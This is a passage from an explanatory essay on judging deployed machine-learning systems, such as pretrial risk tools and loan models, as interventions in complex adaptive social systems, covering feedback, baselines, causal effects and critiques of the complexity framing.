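# Deployed machine-learning systems as interventions in complex adaptive social systems, and the limits of that view

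## The claim, its origin and the terms it needs

Courts, banks, hospitals and schools use machine-learning systems to help decide which defendants wait for trial in jail, which applicants get loans, and which patients or pupils receive extra help. Engineers usually judge such a system by how often its predictions are right. Some researchers in computer science, statistics and the social sciences think this is at best a small part of the right test. They argue that a system changes how people decide and behave once an institution starts using it, and that it should be judged by that whole change, much as a new bail law would be. Some of them go further and describe the society around the system as a complex adaptive system, meaning many interacting agents who change their own rules in response to one another and so produce patterns that nobody planned.

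### What a predictive model does, and what deployment adds

A predictive model is a formula that uses known facts about a person, called features (income, age, number of past arrests) and written *X*, to estimate something unknown, called the outcome and written *Y*. When the outcome is yes or no, the estimate is a score, *R*(*x*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*), which is the probability of the outcome among people whose features are *x*. An institution that wants a yes-or-no classification picks a threshold *t* and treats everyone whose score exceeds *t* as high risk.

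In training, a computer fits the formula to records of past cases whose outcomes the institution already knows, adjusting it until its estimates match those outcomes as closely as possible. Guerzhoy (2019), in the university lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning*, treats "supervised machine learning" as another name for this kind of predictive modelling, usually on larger datasets. To test the model, engineers run it on records held back from training and compare its estimates with the actual outcomes. This gives a measure such as accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that this procedure assumes the model learns from a sample of a population and is then applied to more people from the same population.

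Deployment means putting a trained model into use, so that its outputs reach people who act on them. It puts a decision between the features and the outcomes, which are all that a test on old records involves. Someone acts on the model's score, the action affects the outcome, and engineers then train the next version on records that include the case. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, call the full circuit "the machine learning loop" and follow it from the state of society through measurement, model and action to feedback.

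Some US school districts estimate each student's chance of graduating and spend extra money on the students with poor chances. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that alter what they predict, points out that the districts want the prediction to change the result. If the extra help works, some students with low scores graduate, and testing the model against those outcomes makes it look wrong in the cases where it helped.

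The first of two recurring examples is lending. A bank trains a model on past borrowers, uses it to estimate each applicant's chance of default, and approves those whose risk is low enough. Repaying a loan tends to raise a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so an approval changes the features that later lenders see. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, because its repayment records cover only people approved under an earlier policy. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that testing a model only on approved applicants mismeasures its accuracy and fairness for applicants in general.

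The second example is pretrial risk assessment. After an arrest in the United States, a judge may release the defendant without conditions, release them with conditions such as supervision, set bail, or keep them in jail until trial. A risk assessment tool estimates the chance that the defendant, if released, will miss the court date or commit another crime. By a 2019 count, over 60 per cent of Americans lived in places that use such tools. The judge, rather than the tool, makes the final decision. If the judge keeps a defendant with a high score in jail, nobody finds out whether the score was right, because the defendant had no chance to miss the court date.

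The defendant and the loan applicant are decision subjects, people about whom someone makes a decision with the help of a model's output. The baseline is what the institution does, or would do, without the model. In the courtroom, that is the judge's own discretion. The baseline is easy to forget because computing an accuracy score doesn't require it, but a tool that makes frequent errors may still be an improvement if the judge alone would make more.

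### The claim as four premises

The view can be stated as an argument with four steps. Each step is open to a different kind of objection, discussed in the sections given in brackets.

1. Society is a complex adaptive system. People and institutions keep adjusting to one another, and nobody can read off the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour of the parts. ("Whether a society is a complex adaptive system")
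2. A deployed model is an artifact made within that system. People with particular aims and beliefs built it, from records that other people's conduct produced. (The same section, and "General-purpose models and AI agents" for software that looks more like an agent than an artifact)
3. Deploying the model is an intervention in the system, a deliberate change to it. ("What makes a deployment an intervention")
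4. The model's worth therefore depends on responses that lie outside the model, and evaluators must judge it there. ("How a deployed model changes what it predicts" for the mechanism, "What field studies of deployed systems have measured" for the evidence, and "Testing an intervention when its surroundings adapt" for whether such a judgement is feasible)

The fourth premise is really a conclusion, and its "therefore" depends on an unstated empirical assumption that responses to the system are large enough to change the verdict on it. A bank might apply its model automatically to applicants who know nothing about it, in a market too large for its loans to affect anyone else. Switching the model on would still be an intervention, since some people would get loans they otherwise wouldn't. But nobody would adapt, and the model's accuracy across all applicants, together with the known costs of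 a default and of a wrongful refusal, could come close to settling whether it is worth having.

It can also stand without the first premise. A risk score that every judge ignores is useless whether or not society is a complex adaptive system. Complexity matters for a narrower set of effects, those that spread from one person to another, build up over years or arrive late. One can therefore accept the third and fourth premises and stay agnostic about the first, as part of the literature more or less does.

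### Selbst and the five traps

Researchers were already considering feedback by the late 2010s. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), a short position paper, interpreted what it called emergent bias as "a dynamical feedback phenomenon". A group of computer scientists and social scientists made the fuller argument in January 2019.

The argument starts from abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them while ignoring everything else. The abstraction boundary separates what a designer or analyst models from what they leave out. Researchers on fairness in machine learning mostly drew that boundary around the model and its data. Within it, they defined fairness mathematically, for example as equal error rates for different racial groups, and built models to satisfy those definitions. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019)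 argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, of which a technical tool is only one component, so calling the tool fair on its own is a category mistake. For example, a pretrial tool outputs a risk estimate, but when people ask whether a court is fair, they have in mind its releases, bail amounts and detentions.

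The paper names five traps into which this mistake leads:

- The framing trap is failing to model the entire system over which a social criterion such as fairness is supposed to hold.
- The portability trap is failing to see that an algorithm designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another.
- The formalism trap is failing to account for the full meaning of concepts like fairness, which depend on procedure and context, which people contest, and which no formula can settle.
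- The ripple effect trap is failing to understand how a new technology changes the behaviour and the values of the social system it enters.
- The solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best solution may involve no technology at all.

The framing trap is the easiest to show with numbers. Suppose a tool assesses 100 Black and 100 white defendants and recommends detaining 20 from each group. Its developer can truthfully guarantee that the recommendations contain no racial disparity. But if the judge follows all 20 recommendations for the Black defendants and overrides 10 of those for the white defendants, the court detains 20 per cent of the Black defendants and 10 per cent of the white defendants. The guarantee still holds for the recommendations, but not for the court's decisions. Even overrides with no racial pattern weaken it, because a judge who follows the tool only some of the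 time in effect moves the threshold on which the developer's calculation depended.

Something like this seems to have happened in Kentucky. A law that took effect in 2011 required judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. A 2019 study by Albright, which Liu and colleagues summarise, found that judges became more lenient overall, but that white defendants gained 30 per cent more than Black defendants at low risk and 62 per cent more at moderate risk. The study compares the years before and after the law, without random assignment, so other changes may explain part of the gap. A smaller gap remained after Albright adjusted for differences among judges over time.

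A designer falls into the framing trap by leaving out the judge's habits, even if those habits are stable. The ripple effect trap concerns habits that change because the tool is there. Selbst and colleagues explain that before risk assessment, a probation officer would typically give the judge a recommendation based on observing the defendant. Afterwards the judge also sees a calculated number. She may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or resent a private company's intrusion on her work, and her reaction may change over several hundred cases. Defendants can adapt too. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, drew partly on a questionnaire that asked how many of a person's friends had been arrested. Defendants who realize how their answer could affect their score have a reason to lie, and if they do, a model that assumes honest answers will misjudge their risk.

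An institution's purposes can also shift. Criminal sentencing has at least seven recognised rationales, including deterrence, retribution and rehabilitation. A score for the likelihood of reoffending bears mainly on one, keeping dangerous people off the streets, and the worry is that judges will come to favour that purpose because it has a number attached. Power can shift too, as an older case from medicine illustrates. When two otherwise identical hospitals acquired CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle over who could run them and interpret the images.

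The evidence for all this is examples and earlier case studies, which show that a fairness guarantee can fail in these ways but not how often one does. The practical advice is for designers to draw the boundary around at least one social element as well as the technical one and, before building anything, to compare the proposed tool with the existing human process and with policies that would make the tool unnecessary, such as a presumption of release for people charged with non-violent crimes.

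### From social context to complex systems, and from prediction to intervention

*Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020), a paper mostly by researchers at Google and DeepMind, argues that telling designers to include the social context is of limited use if nobody can say what that context is. The literature, it notes, used "sociotechnical puzzle", "complex social reality" and "the broader context" interchangeably. Following the sociologist Walter Buckley, who called society a complex adaptive system in the 1960s, the paper defines societal context as a complex adaptive system made up of agents, precepts (the beliefs and internal rules that drive agents) and artifacts. The first three premises come from this paper. Its subsection "ML Systems as Artifacts and Interventions" describes a deployed model as an intervention meant to solve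 a problem as certain people perceive it. If those people have misunderstood the problem, the model will reflect their misunderstanding.

Martin (2023), in *Using societal context knowledge to foster the responsible application of AI*, later gave the example of a widely used American healthcare algorithm that identified patients with complex needs for special programmes, using spending on care as the measure of need. On this account, its designers believed that serious illness raises spending for everybody. But Black patients, who on average had less access to care and more undiagnosed illness, did not always spend more when they were sicker, so the algorithm missed people it should have identified.

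The restatement by Liu and colleagues appeared in July 2025. It grew out of a five-day workshop in Banff, Canada, and has more than thirty authors from computer science, statistics, law and the social sciences. Its thesis is that using a prediction system amounts to changing policy, so research should move from a "prediction-focused paradigm" to an "interventionist" one. It cites neither the 2019 paper on the five traps nor the 2020 paper on complex systems, although Suresh Venkatasubramanian co-wrote both the 2019 paper and this one. The restatement probably reached a similar view independently rather than deriving it from the earlier papers. That slightly strengthens the case for the claim, but it also means that the "school" is less unified than the word suggests.

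The two later papers disagree about the healthcare algorithm. Martin blames the designers' false theory and proposes involving people who have lived with the problem. Liu and colleagues caution against attributing the choice of spending to naivety, because hospitals collect data largely to bill insurers, so their records contain costs. They focus on the institution and the effects of its decisions.

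The two groups differ in the same way in the rest of their work. Martin and colleagues widen the model of society. For a new lending rule, they would include borrowers, communities and the bank's own assumptions, and simulate how credit scores diverge over decades. Liu and colleagues make the causal question more specific. They would ask what a particular score changes in a particular decision, and how that decision affects the applicant, compared with the baseline. An even more recent paper, *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026), takes the same approach as Liu and colleagues but counts effects on the fairness of the procedure as well as on outcomes.

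A simulation can include almost anything, so its results may depend a good deal on what the modeller chose to include. The standard causal methods give sharper answers, but they usually assume that treating one person does not affect anyone else's outcome. Liu and colleagues concede that this assumption is vulnerable in social settings, and in a complex adaptive system it is likely to be among the first to fail.

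## Whether a society is a complex adaptive system

If a society is a complex adaptive system, a risk tool that changes one judge's habits can affect defendants who never come before her. The usual definition, given in *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006), is a system with many interacting components, called agents, that adapt or learn. The agents act at the same time and send one another signals. Each follows rules of the form "if this signal, then that action". Groups of rules become routines that an agent can reuse in new situations. Agents also change their rules, usually in ways that improve their own results.

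In a courthouse, one such rule might be a judge's habit of setting bail whenever the defendant has missed a court date before. How she changes the rule depends on the feedback she gets. Holland points out that agents rarely get clear information about which of their past actions led to success, much as a chess player finds out only at the end of the game that she has won. A judge finds out when someone she released commits a serious crime, but she gets no comparable feedback about the people she jailed needlessly. If she adjusts to this feedback, she will probably jail more people over time, so an agent can adapt without getting better by anyone else's standard.

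### Engines, weather and courts

A jet engine has thousands of parts but is not a complex adaptive system. Andersson and Törnberg (2018), in *Wickedness and the anatomy of complexity*, class technology of this kind as complicated. Each part has a job that few other parts could take over, and no part has aims of its own; an exhaust manifold does not compete with the engine. An engineer can therefore test the parts one at a time and expect the whole to behave as designed.

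Weather is complex without being adaptive. Warm air, cold air and water vapour act on one another, and can form a storm that could not be predicted from any single parcel of air. But the way air responds to heat does not change because of how last year's storms turned out or because a forecaster announced rain. *Challenges in Complex Systems Science* (2012) makes the same distinction, saying that beyond a certain level of complexity, systems start to learn and to modify their behaviour as their surroundings change. Defence lawyers adapt in this way when they notice that a judge has begun to follow the risk scores.

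Having many members does not by itself make a society a complex system. Heylighen, Cilliers and Gershenson, in *Complexity and Philosophy*, place complex systems between crystals and gases. The parts of a crystal depend on one another by strict rules, so its behaviour is easy to work out. The molecules of a gas move almost independently, so their average behaviour is easy to predict even though no single molecule's is. People in a society are partly independent and partly tied to one another, so neither strict rules nor averages can reliably predict how the society will behave.

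The phrase "complex adaptive system" is older than the field that popularized it. Buckley used it in 1968 to argue against the view that a society tends to return to its former state after a disturbance. *An introduction to "Society as a complex adaptive system"*, written for a reprint of Buckley's essay, traces that view to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who had written his thesis on equilibrium in elastic solids. Buckley thought that a disturbed society builds new structure instead. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico later took up the phrase, mostly without crediting Buckley. In a 1993 institute working paper, Holland called complex adaptive systems "above all 'social' systems" and hoped to find general principles for economies, immune systems and brains. At the end of the 1990s, Robert Axelrod and Michael Cohen supplied a vocabulary of agents, strategies and artifacts,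 much of which reappears in the work on machine learning.

### Nine properties in one county's courts

Martin and colleagues say that a complex adaptive system has many active elements that continuously interact, and they list nine further properties. Their examples are mostly ants and proteins. In a county that has just given its judges a pretrial risk tool, the nine might look like this (the cases are invented):

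| Property | What one would see if it held | What one would see if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed control | Judges, prosecutors and police follow their own rules of thumb, and nobody can set next month's jail population | The chief judge picks a detention rate and gets it |
| Aggregation | The prosecutors' office has a charging policy that outlasts the people in it | The habits of the individual prosecutors explain everything the office does |
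| Adaptation | Lawyers change what they ask for once they see how judges treat the scores | Lawyers argue as they did before the tool arrived |
| Non-linearity | Lowering the threshold changes little until the jail is full, and then judges abruptly start releasing people | Each step of the threshold has about the same effect |
| Feedback | Detained people lose jobs, some commit new offences, and the new arrests raise later scores | Detention has no effect on later arrests |
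| Delay | The effect on arrests appears two years later, after officials have already judged the tool | The full effect appears within weeks |
| History | Two counties with the same law and caseload treat a score differently because one remembers a notorious release | Counties that match today behave alike, whatever their pasts |
| Chance | The same file leads to jail or release depending on who is on duty | The same file always gets the same decision |
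| Emergence | A "going rate" for bail develops that nobody set | Every regularity goes back to a rule or an order |

A real court system would probably show most of the properties in the middle column to some degree. This supports the premise less than it seems to, because several of the properties are very common. A thermostat has feedback, a lottery has chance, and weather has both, along with non-linearity and emergence. Adaptation separates the court from the weather, and distributed control is the main property that separates it from the engine, so these two rows deserve the closest look. A county's courts might lack both properties if a strict statute dictated nearly every decision.

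Martin and colleagues do not run such a test. They adopt the framework because, they say, it has been applied successfully to supply chains, organisations, health care and economies. Some years earlier, Heylighen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the approach, wrote that applications to the social sciences "have not been very productive". The record may have improved between the two papers, but use by many researchers is poor evidence that a framework fits.

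### Agents, precepts and artifacts

The list of properties describes how such a system behaves. To describe what a society contains, Martin and colleagues use three kinds of element.

Agents are those who act, such as the judge, the defendant and the prosecutor. Groups of agents, such as a family, a court or the company that sells the risk tool, are meta-agents. Precepts are the internal rules that drive agents, including people's values, stereotypes and beliefs about how the world works. The idea comes from Holland's account, surveyed in *Adaptive Computation* (2016), in which agents build internal models of their surroundings, use them to make predictions, and update them. Artifacts are whatever the agents' behaviour produces, including laws, buildings, arrest records and machine-learning systems.

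The three form a loop. A police officer's belief that a neighbourhood is dangerous leads to more patrols there, which lead to more recorded arrests. The records then confirm the belief, for the officer and for anyone who trains a model on them. Precepts are hard to observe directly, so an analyst has to infer them from artifacts, which include the training data for a risk tool.

Four kinds of precept matter most on this account, and a pretrial tool shows why.

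- **Perceived needs.** Criminal justice organisations see a need for better decisions about pretrial risk, and tools such as COMPAS answer it. A defendant's family may see a need to have a wage earner at home.
- **Perceived problems.** A problem is the gap between a need and how far someone thinks it is already met. A court administrator may see too many missed hearings where a defence lawyer sees too many people in jail because they cannot pay bail.
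- **Causal theories.** These are beliefs about what produces the problem. One theory is that certain kinds of people skip court. Another is that people forget the date, cannot get time off work or have no way to travel.
- **Goals and strategies.** Someone who holds the first theory will want a score and will detain or supervise the people with high ones. Someone who holds the second will want to send reminders and pay bus fares.

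Both theories of missed hearings can fit the same records equally well. If people without cars miss court more often, a model will give them higher scores whichever theory is true, and those scores may be accurate. The county therefore can't use the model's accuracy to decide whether to pay for a jail bed or a bus ticket. This seems to be the most useful point in the taxonomy, and it doesn't depend on anything specific to complex systems.

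The scheme is a loose classification, and Martin and colleagues admit that its categories overlap. They describe the criminal justice system as an artifact, a meta-agent and a complex adaptive system at once. They treat machine-learning systems mainly as artifacts but allow that one can also be an agent, which matters more for the software discussed in "General-purpose models and AI agents" than for a bail score. The scheme works better as a checklist of whose beliefs went into a tool than as a theory for predicting what the tool will do.

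### Complex, or worse?

One serious objection to treating a society as a complex adaptive system comes from people who study complex systems. Andersson, Törnberg and Törnberg (2014) argue in *Societal Systems* that societies are both complex and complicated, and that this combination makes them a distinct class of system that methods designed for either property alone will not handle well. Törnberg (2017) explains the difficulty in *Worse than Complex* by asking why those methods work where they do.

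Researchers can study a machine by varying one component while holding the others still, because each function sits in a particular component. This does not work for a flock of birds, because the flock's shape is not located in any one bird. But the birds are alike and fairly simple, so a modeller can guess a few rules for one bird, simulate thousands of copies and see whether a flock appears. The two methods depend on different kinds of simplicity, and a court has neither. Unlike a bird in a flock, a judge has a career, colleagues and opinions about what bail is for, and replacing her with another judge may change the results. She can also ignore the tool, which a machine component could not do.

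Both methods also need background conditions to stay the same for long enough. Törnberg gives the example of traffic, which one can study over minutes or hours because the roads, vehicles and regulations don't change in that time. A court system has no comparable period of stability. During a three-year study of a risk tool, a county may elect new judges, amend its bail law and install a new version of the software, and some of these changes may be responses to the tool.

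Andersson and colleagues call systems of this kind "wicked", after "wicked problem", an older term for a social problem that seems to produce new problems whenever somebody tries to solve it. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and the environment, applies the idea to AI deployments. It argues that an evaluation of how well the AI does its task does not cover consequences that arise from interactions between components.

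A society still meets Holland's definition, because it has many agents who interact and learn. Martin and colleagues also leave room for designed structure, since they count laws and organisations as artifacts. But meeting the definition doesn't make results about other complex adaptive systems apply to societies. A result about simulated flocks, or about markets of simple traders, is not evidence about courts. Haynes, Hart and colleagues (2023) give a similar warning about models from ecology in *The contribution of a complex systems-based approach to progressive social resilience*, because people hold values, and a change in those values can reorganise the system. The simulations that Martin and colleagues favour use stocks and flows instead of individual agents, but they too usually keep the same equations from start to finish ("Simulating a deployment with stocks, flows and delays").

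The objection also has limits. It rests on definitions and examples, and Andersson and Törnberg concede that placing a given system on their diagram "remains hard and potentially contentious". Designed structure can also make prediction easier. Törnberg has a separate category for organisations made up of people with their own agendas. These organisations need constant and considerable effort to keep their members working towards the same end. Courts put a good deal of effort into this through appeals, training and written rules. A judge at a bail hearing chooses among a few options, and her next decision is much easier to study than the county's crime rate ten years from now.

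People can also make their institutions simpler on purpose. *Challenges in Complex Systems Science* recommends this for markets and other social arrangements that are too complex to control. If a legislature required release for certain minor charges, judges could not respond to the score in those cases, although prosecutors could still respond by choosing a different charge.

### Restricted and general complexity

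A more radical criticism is that nobody can fully model a complex system. In his 2005 talk *Restricted Complexity, General Complexity*, the French sociologist Edgar Morin distinguished two ideas of complexity. Restricted complexity is his term for what the Santa Fe researchers study, which is systems with many interacting processes whose laws they try to find with formal models. Morin credits this work with important advances but thinks it recognises complexity only by "decomplexifying" it. *Complex Systems Science* (2012), a critical study of complexity research, likewise concludes that the field's aim is to turn complex systems into complicated ones that models and computers can handle.

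General complexity is the view that this conversion always loses something, because the parts and the whole make each other what they are. People produce a society by interacting, and the society produces them by giving them a language and a culture, so no one could specify the people first and then calculate the society from them.

Morin's main practical example is the Aswan dam, which Egypt built to regulate the Nile and generate electricity. The dam also held back fish that people along the river ate and silt that had fertilised the valley, and farmers left their fields for overcrowded cities such as Cairo. The silt piling up behind the dam now weakens it. Morin concludes that decisions made in a purely technical and economic frame are liable to end in disaster, not that Egypt should have left the river alone. This is a good warning for anyone installing software in a court. But a hydrologist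 or an economist can model silt, fish and migration, so the example supports building wider models more than it supports the claim that modelling is impossible.

The philosopher Paul Cilliers argued that a complex system is incompressible, meaning that no accurate representation of it is simpler than the system itself. *The games we play* (Birhane and Sumpter, 2022) applies this idea to machine learning and distinguishes three approaches. In closed machine learning, a model learns from data with as little human input as possible. In partially open machine learning, an expert designs a mathematical model of the system and uses learning to fill in its parameters. In open machine learning, people who know the subject build several models, which may contradict one another, and use each for a different question.

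Birhane and Sumpter argue that closed learning does well where the problem has clear boundaries. A board game has fixed rules, and a weather forecast for the next few hours uses readings from fixed instruments. Criminal behaviour has no such boundaries, because what counts as a crime depends on law, history and who holds power. (The section "Where the system ends and who draws the line" covers how analysts choose boundaries.) They therefore think that attempts to predict "criminality" rest on a misconception that more data will not correct.

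They illustrate the open approach with football. One standard model treats goals as independent events that occur at a rate set by the relative quality of the two teams. Bookmakers use it and do better than their customers. Players have no use for it because they want to know which passes are likely to work against their opponent. Other models can be used to work that out, and still others to detect bias in refereeing. No model is the true one, and how useful each is depends on who is using it.

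The football example also counts against a strong reading of incompressibility. Players adapt to one another throughout a match, yet a very simple model still predicts results well enough to make money. A model can leave things out and still serve its purpose. Pretrial tools predict a missed hearing or a new arrest, which courts and police record, rather than criminality in general. These records may be a poor stand-in for what the court cares about, but that is a measurement problem, and raising it doesn't require a theory of complexity. Birhane and Sumpter's argument is much stronger against software that claims to detect criminals from their faces.

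A bookmaker can rely on old results because the forecast has little effect on the match. If the referee used the forecast to award penalties, the old results would no longer be a safe guide. Judges use a pretrial score in their decisions from the first day, and "How a deployed model changes what it predicts" gives the mathematics of that situation.

General complexity is also too broad to make the premise informative. Morin holds that every system is complex by nature and mentions the water molecule, which has properties that neither hydrogen nor oxygen has alone. In this sense, calling society complex does not distinguish it from a water molecule and implies nothing about bail tools.

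### What the label adds

Supporters can answer that the label only has to help evaluators decide where to look. Holland doubted that the field needed precise definitions, since biology has advanced without a sharp definition of life or of species. Gershenson and Heylighen (2005), in *How can we think the complex?*, accept that there is no clear line between simple and complex systems and no universal measure of complexity. At most, one can sometimes say that one system is more complex than another. On this reading, evaluators can use the premise as a reminder to ask how people such as lawyers and police respond to a deployed system, and what happens in later years.

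The reminder that a society is a complex adaptive system is hard to fault, but it can be nearly empty. *Five Questions on Complexity* concedes that noting that everything is connected to everything else helps little with concrete problems. The label improves on the remark that social systems are complicated only if it changes what evaluators expect.

Calling a society a complex adaptive system does imply some testable predictions. Suppose a county keeps the same risk-assessment tool, the same law and the same mix of defendants for five years. The tool's effect on detention should stay about the same if the county's courts are merely complicated, like an engine, but should drift if they are adaptive, as judges and lawyers learn. In that case, an evaluation of the first six months will mislead. An economist would expect the same drift because people respond to incentives, so the prediction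 is not unique to complexity theory.

Drift is also not enough to distinguish Buckley's picture of society from Pareto's. We would expect a system that returns to equilibrium to produce a detention rate that falls when the tool arrives and then climbs back to its old level. Withdrawing the tool after several years would be more informative. Pareto's picture would fit if the court went back to its old habits, while Buckley's would fit better if judges and lawyers kept the routines they had developed around the score.

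If the label is right, courts that start out alike may also develop differently, since similar conditions in complex systems can lead to very different outcomes, as Törnberg notes. Evaluators who believe this will want to study a tool in many courts rather than one. The claim is difficult to confirm because no two courts match in every respect, so an unnoticed initial difference could always explain why their outcomes differed.

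Holland's boldest generalisation, that every carefully studied complex adaptive system has lever points, is even harder to use. At a lever point, a simple intervention has a lasting and directed effect, as a vaccine does on the immune system. Holland adds that there is no theory for finding them. A reformer who fails to find the lever point in a bail system can therefore always suppose that it lies somewhere else.

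None of these expectations includes how large the effect will be. A court system could have all nine properties and still respond to a risk tool too weakly to change the evaluation of that tool. Only measurements in working courts can show whether the response is that weak.

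## What makes a deployment an intervention

To measure how a court responds to a risk tool, an evaluator first has to specify what the county did. It may have bought software, trained its clerks, put a risk score at the top of every file and told judges to release anyone below a certain score. Researchers use the word "intervention" in at least three senses, which cover different parts of what the county did. Deploying a model is almost trivially an intervention in one of these senses, but often isn't one in another.

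### Three meanings of the word

In causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, an intervention sets one variable, *D*, to a chosen value, *d*. Judea Pearl writes this as do(*D* = *d*). *Causality, mediation and time* explains it as surgery on a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The surgery removes the arrows that point to *D* and changes nothing else.

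Suppose a county has 100 defendants with long criminal records and 100 with short ones. Within a year the police will rearrest half of those with long records and a tenth of those with short records, whether or not they were jailed before trial. The judge jails 80 defendants with long records and 20 with short ones. The rearrest rate is then 42 per cent among the jailed and 18 per cent among the released, which makes jail appear to cause crime, although the rate would have been 30 per cent whether she had jailed everybody or released everybody. In symbols, P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1) is 0.42 and P(*Y* = 1 | do(*D* = 1)) is 0.30. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) uses the more everyday example of ice cream and crime, where cutting ice cream sales would be unlikely to affect crime.

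People who evaluate social programmes define an intervention more broadly, as a package of resources and activities an organisation puts together to improve some outcome. Liu and colleagues borrow these evaluators' "logic model", a diagram that runs from inputs through activities to outcomes. For a risk tool, the inputs include staff time and arrest records, the activities include scoring and hearings, and the outcomes range from this month's detentions to public safety years later. A new model is then a change to the programme, to be compared, at its full cost, with other changes the county could have made, such as hiring more pretrial staff.

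A third meaning comes from public health. Large American projects to prevent heart disease in the 1980s and 1990s had disappointing results. Hawe, Shiell and Riley (2009), in *Theorising Interventions as Events in Systems*, think this was partly because the projects focused too much on the intervention package and too little on the places that received it. They propose treating an intervention as an event in the history of a system. It changes who deals with whom, moves resources around and displaces existing activities. Some interventions leave a lasting mark while others "wash out", and an intervention counts as an event only if it changes the future course of the system.

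Hawe and colleagues' main example is an imaginary agency with 15 staff that wants to reduce postnatal depression. Twelve start using new screening guidelines, three join a group that lobbies the city council, and another three join a group for mothers. The usual evaluation would measure whether depression fell. Hawe and colleagues would also map who is now in contact with whom, because four of the 15 had no links to the others beforehand, and the new links may outlast the guidelines.

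In a courthouse, this way of thinking draws attention to effects that a test of the score would miss. The pretrial officer who explains the scores may become someone judges call for advice. She may also have stopped calling defendants to remind them of their court dates, because she now spends the morning entering data. If more people then miss their hearings, the cause is the lost reminder calls, however accurate the score is. Hawe and colleagues wrote that they had not yet found a study that systematically described what people stopped doing to make room for an intervention.

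The programme and event senses also differ on what counts as repeating an intervention. In the programme sense, it is a standard package that should look alike at every site. For Hawe and colleagues, its function should stay the same but its form may vary. One court might print the score in the file and another might have an officer present it aloud, as long as both serve the same purpose.

### From score to decision to outcome

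The framework of Liu and colleagues mostly uses the causal sense. In it, the score *R* influences the decision *D*, which in turn influences the outcome *Y*. Each person has a potential outcome for every decision the institution might make. If *D* = 1 means tutoring and *D* = 0 means none, *Y*(1) is a pupil's outcome with tutoring and *Y*(0) is the same pupil's outcome without it. The effect of tutoring on that pupil is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0).

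Nobody can observe a pupil's outcome both with tutoring, *Y*(1), and without it, *Y*(0), since the pupil either gets the tutoring or doesn't. Researchers therefore estimate average effects, either for everyone, E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)], or for people with particular features, E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X*]. To estimate these from records, they need similar people who received different decisions, and the records must contain whatever influenced both the decision and the outcome. The second requirement fails if a defendant's manner in court is related to the outcome and sways the judge, but nobody writes it down. Random assignment avoids this problem because it prevents such factors from influencing the decision.

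The chain separates whether a score changes decisions from whether those changes improve outcomes, which a measure of accuracy does not. If a score leads a judge to decide differently in five cases out of 100, and one in five of those changes prevents a missed hearing, the tool prevents one missed hearing per 100 defendants. A more accurate score won't help much if the judge still changes only five decisions, and it may be easier to improve what happens to those five people.

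This multiplication works only if the score affects outcomes through that decision alone. Liu and colleagues point out that a prediction made for one decision can affect others, and that a pretrial score may also influence plea bargaining. A prosecutor who sees a high score might offer a harsher deal, which would change the defendant's life even if the bail decision stayed the same.

Treating the score itself as the variable also poses a technical problem. The score is a fixed function of the features, so defendants with the same features always get the same score, which leaves no one with the same features and a different score to compare them with. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers avoided this problem by using software to compute a score for every case and randomizing whether the judge saw it.

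### Compared with what?

An effect is a difference from some alternative, and critics of algorithms often pick an alternative that no institution uses. In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022), Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang ask which existing method an algorithm would replace. Much research compares algorithms with human judgement, but American agencies that hand out scarce help mostly use categories rather than letting caseworkers choose freely. Officials decide which attributes should count, group measurements such as income into bands, and write rules that give some combinations priority over others.

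Johnson and Zhang studied waiting lists for housing vouchers and formulas for school funding. In Liu and colleagues' summary of the housing case, the priority categories mixed traditional ideas about the "deserving poor" with local ties and health needs, and were not based on any stated housing outcome. Even a model with frequent errors might improve on a list that puts local residents first. *A Baseline that Matters* compares these categories with a range of models that predict almost equally well, since an agency could have ended up with any of them.

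De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, also insist on comparing a model with existing practice, whether that is a manual rule, an informal bias or doing nothing. From their experience of government projects, they remark that organisations often resist spelling out their current practice because it is embarrassing. They reject comparison with a world without the model, arguing that nobody can observe that world once the model is in use.

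That seems right on the day of the decision but less so later. After three years, current practice includes the tool, and the old practice would probably have changed anyway as judges retired and legislators passed reforms. The county needs to know what its courts would be doing now without the tool. It can't observe this directly, but it can estimate it from cases or courts where the tool still isn't used ("Testing an intervention when its surroundings adapt" covers the difficulties).

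### Who should get the tutoring

The choice between predicting risk and predicting effect matters most when help is scarce. Suppose a school has 100 tutoring places and two groups of 100 pupils. In the high-risk group, 80 per cent drop out without tutoring and 78 per cent with it. In the medium-risk group, 40 per cent drop out without tutoring and 20 per cent with it. The school's risk model identifies each pupil's group perfectly.

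Giving every place to the high-risk group prevents two dropouts, while giving them all to the medium-risk group prevents 20. A lottery would, on average, give 50 places to each group and prevent 11, so targeting by the accurate model's risk scores does much worse here than choosing at random. Targeting by risk ranks pupils by their chance of dropping out without a place, E[*Y*(0) | *X*], where *Y* = 1 means dropping out. Targeting by effect ranks them by how much a place reduces that chance, E[*Y*(0) − *Y*(1) | *X*].

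If tutoring instead cut dropout by a quarter in both groups, from 80 to 60 per cent and from 40 to 30, the high-risk group would be the right choice, because tutoring would prevent 20 dropouts for every 100 students there, compared with ten in the other group. The right choice depends on how the effect of tutoring varies with risk, and a school can't learn that from risk predictions alone, however accurate they are. Liu and colleagues discuss a programme that scored unemployed Americans from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to stay on benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment services. A 2003 study of the programme by Black and colleagues found that expected time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

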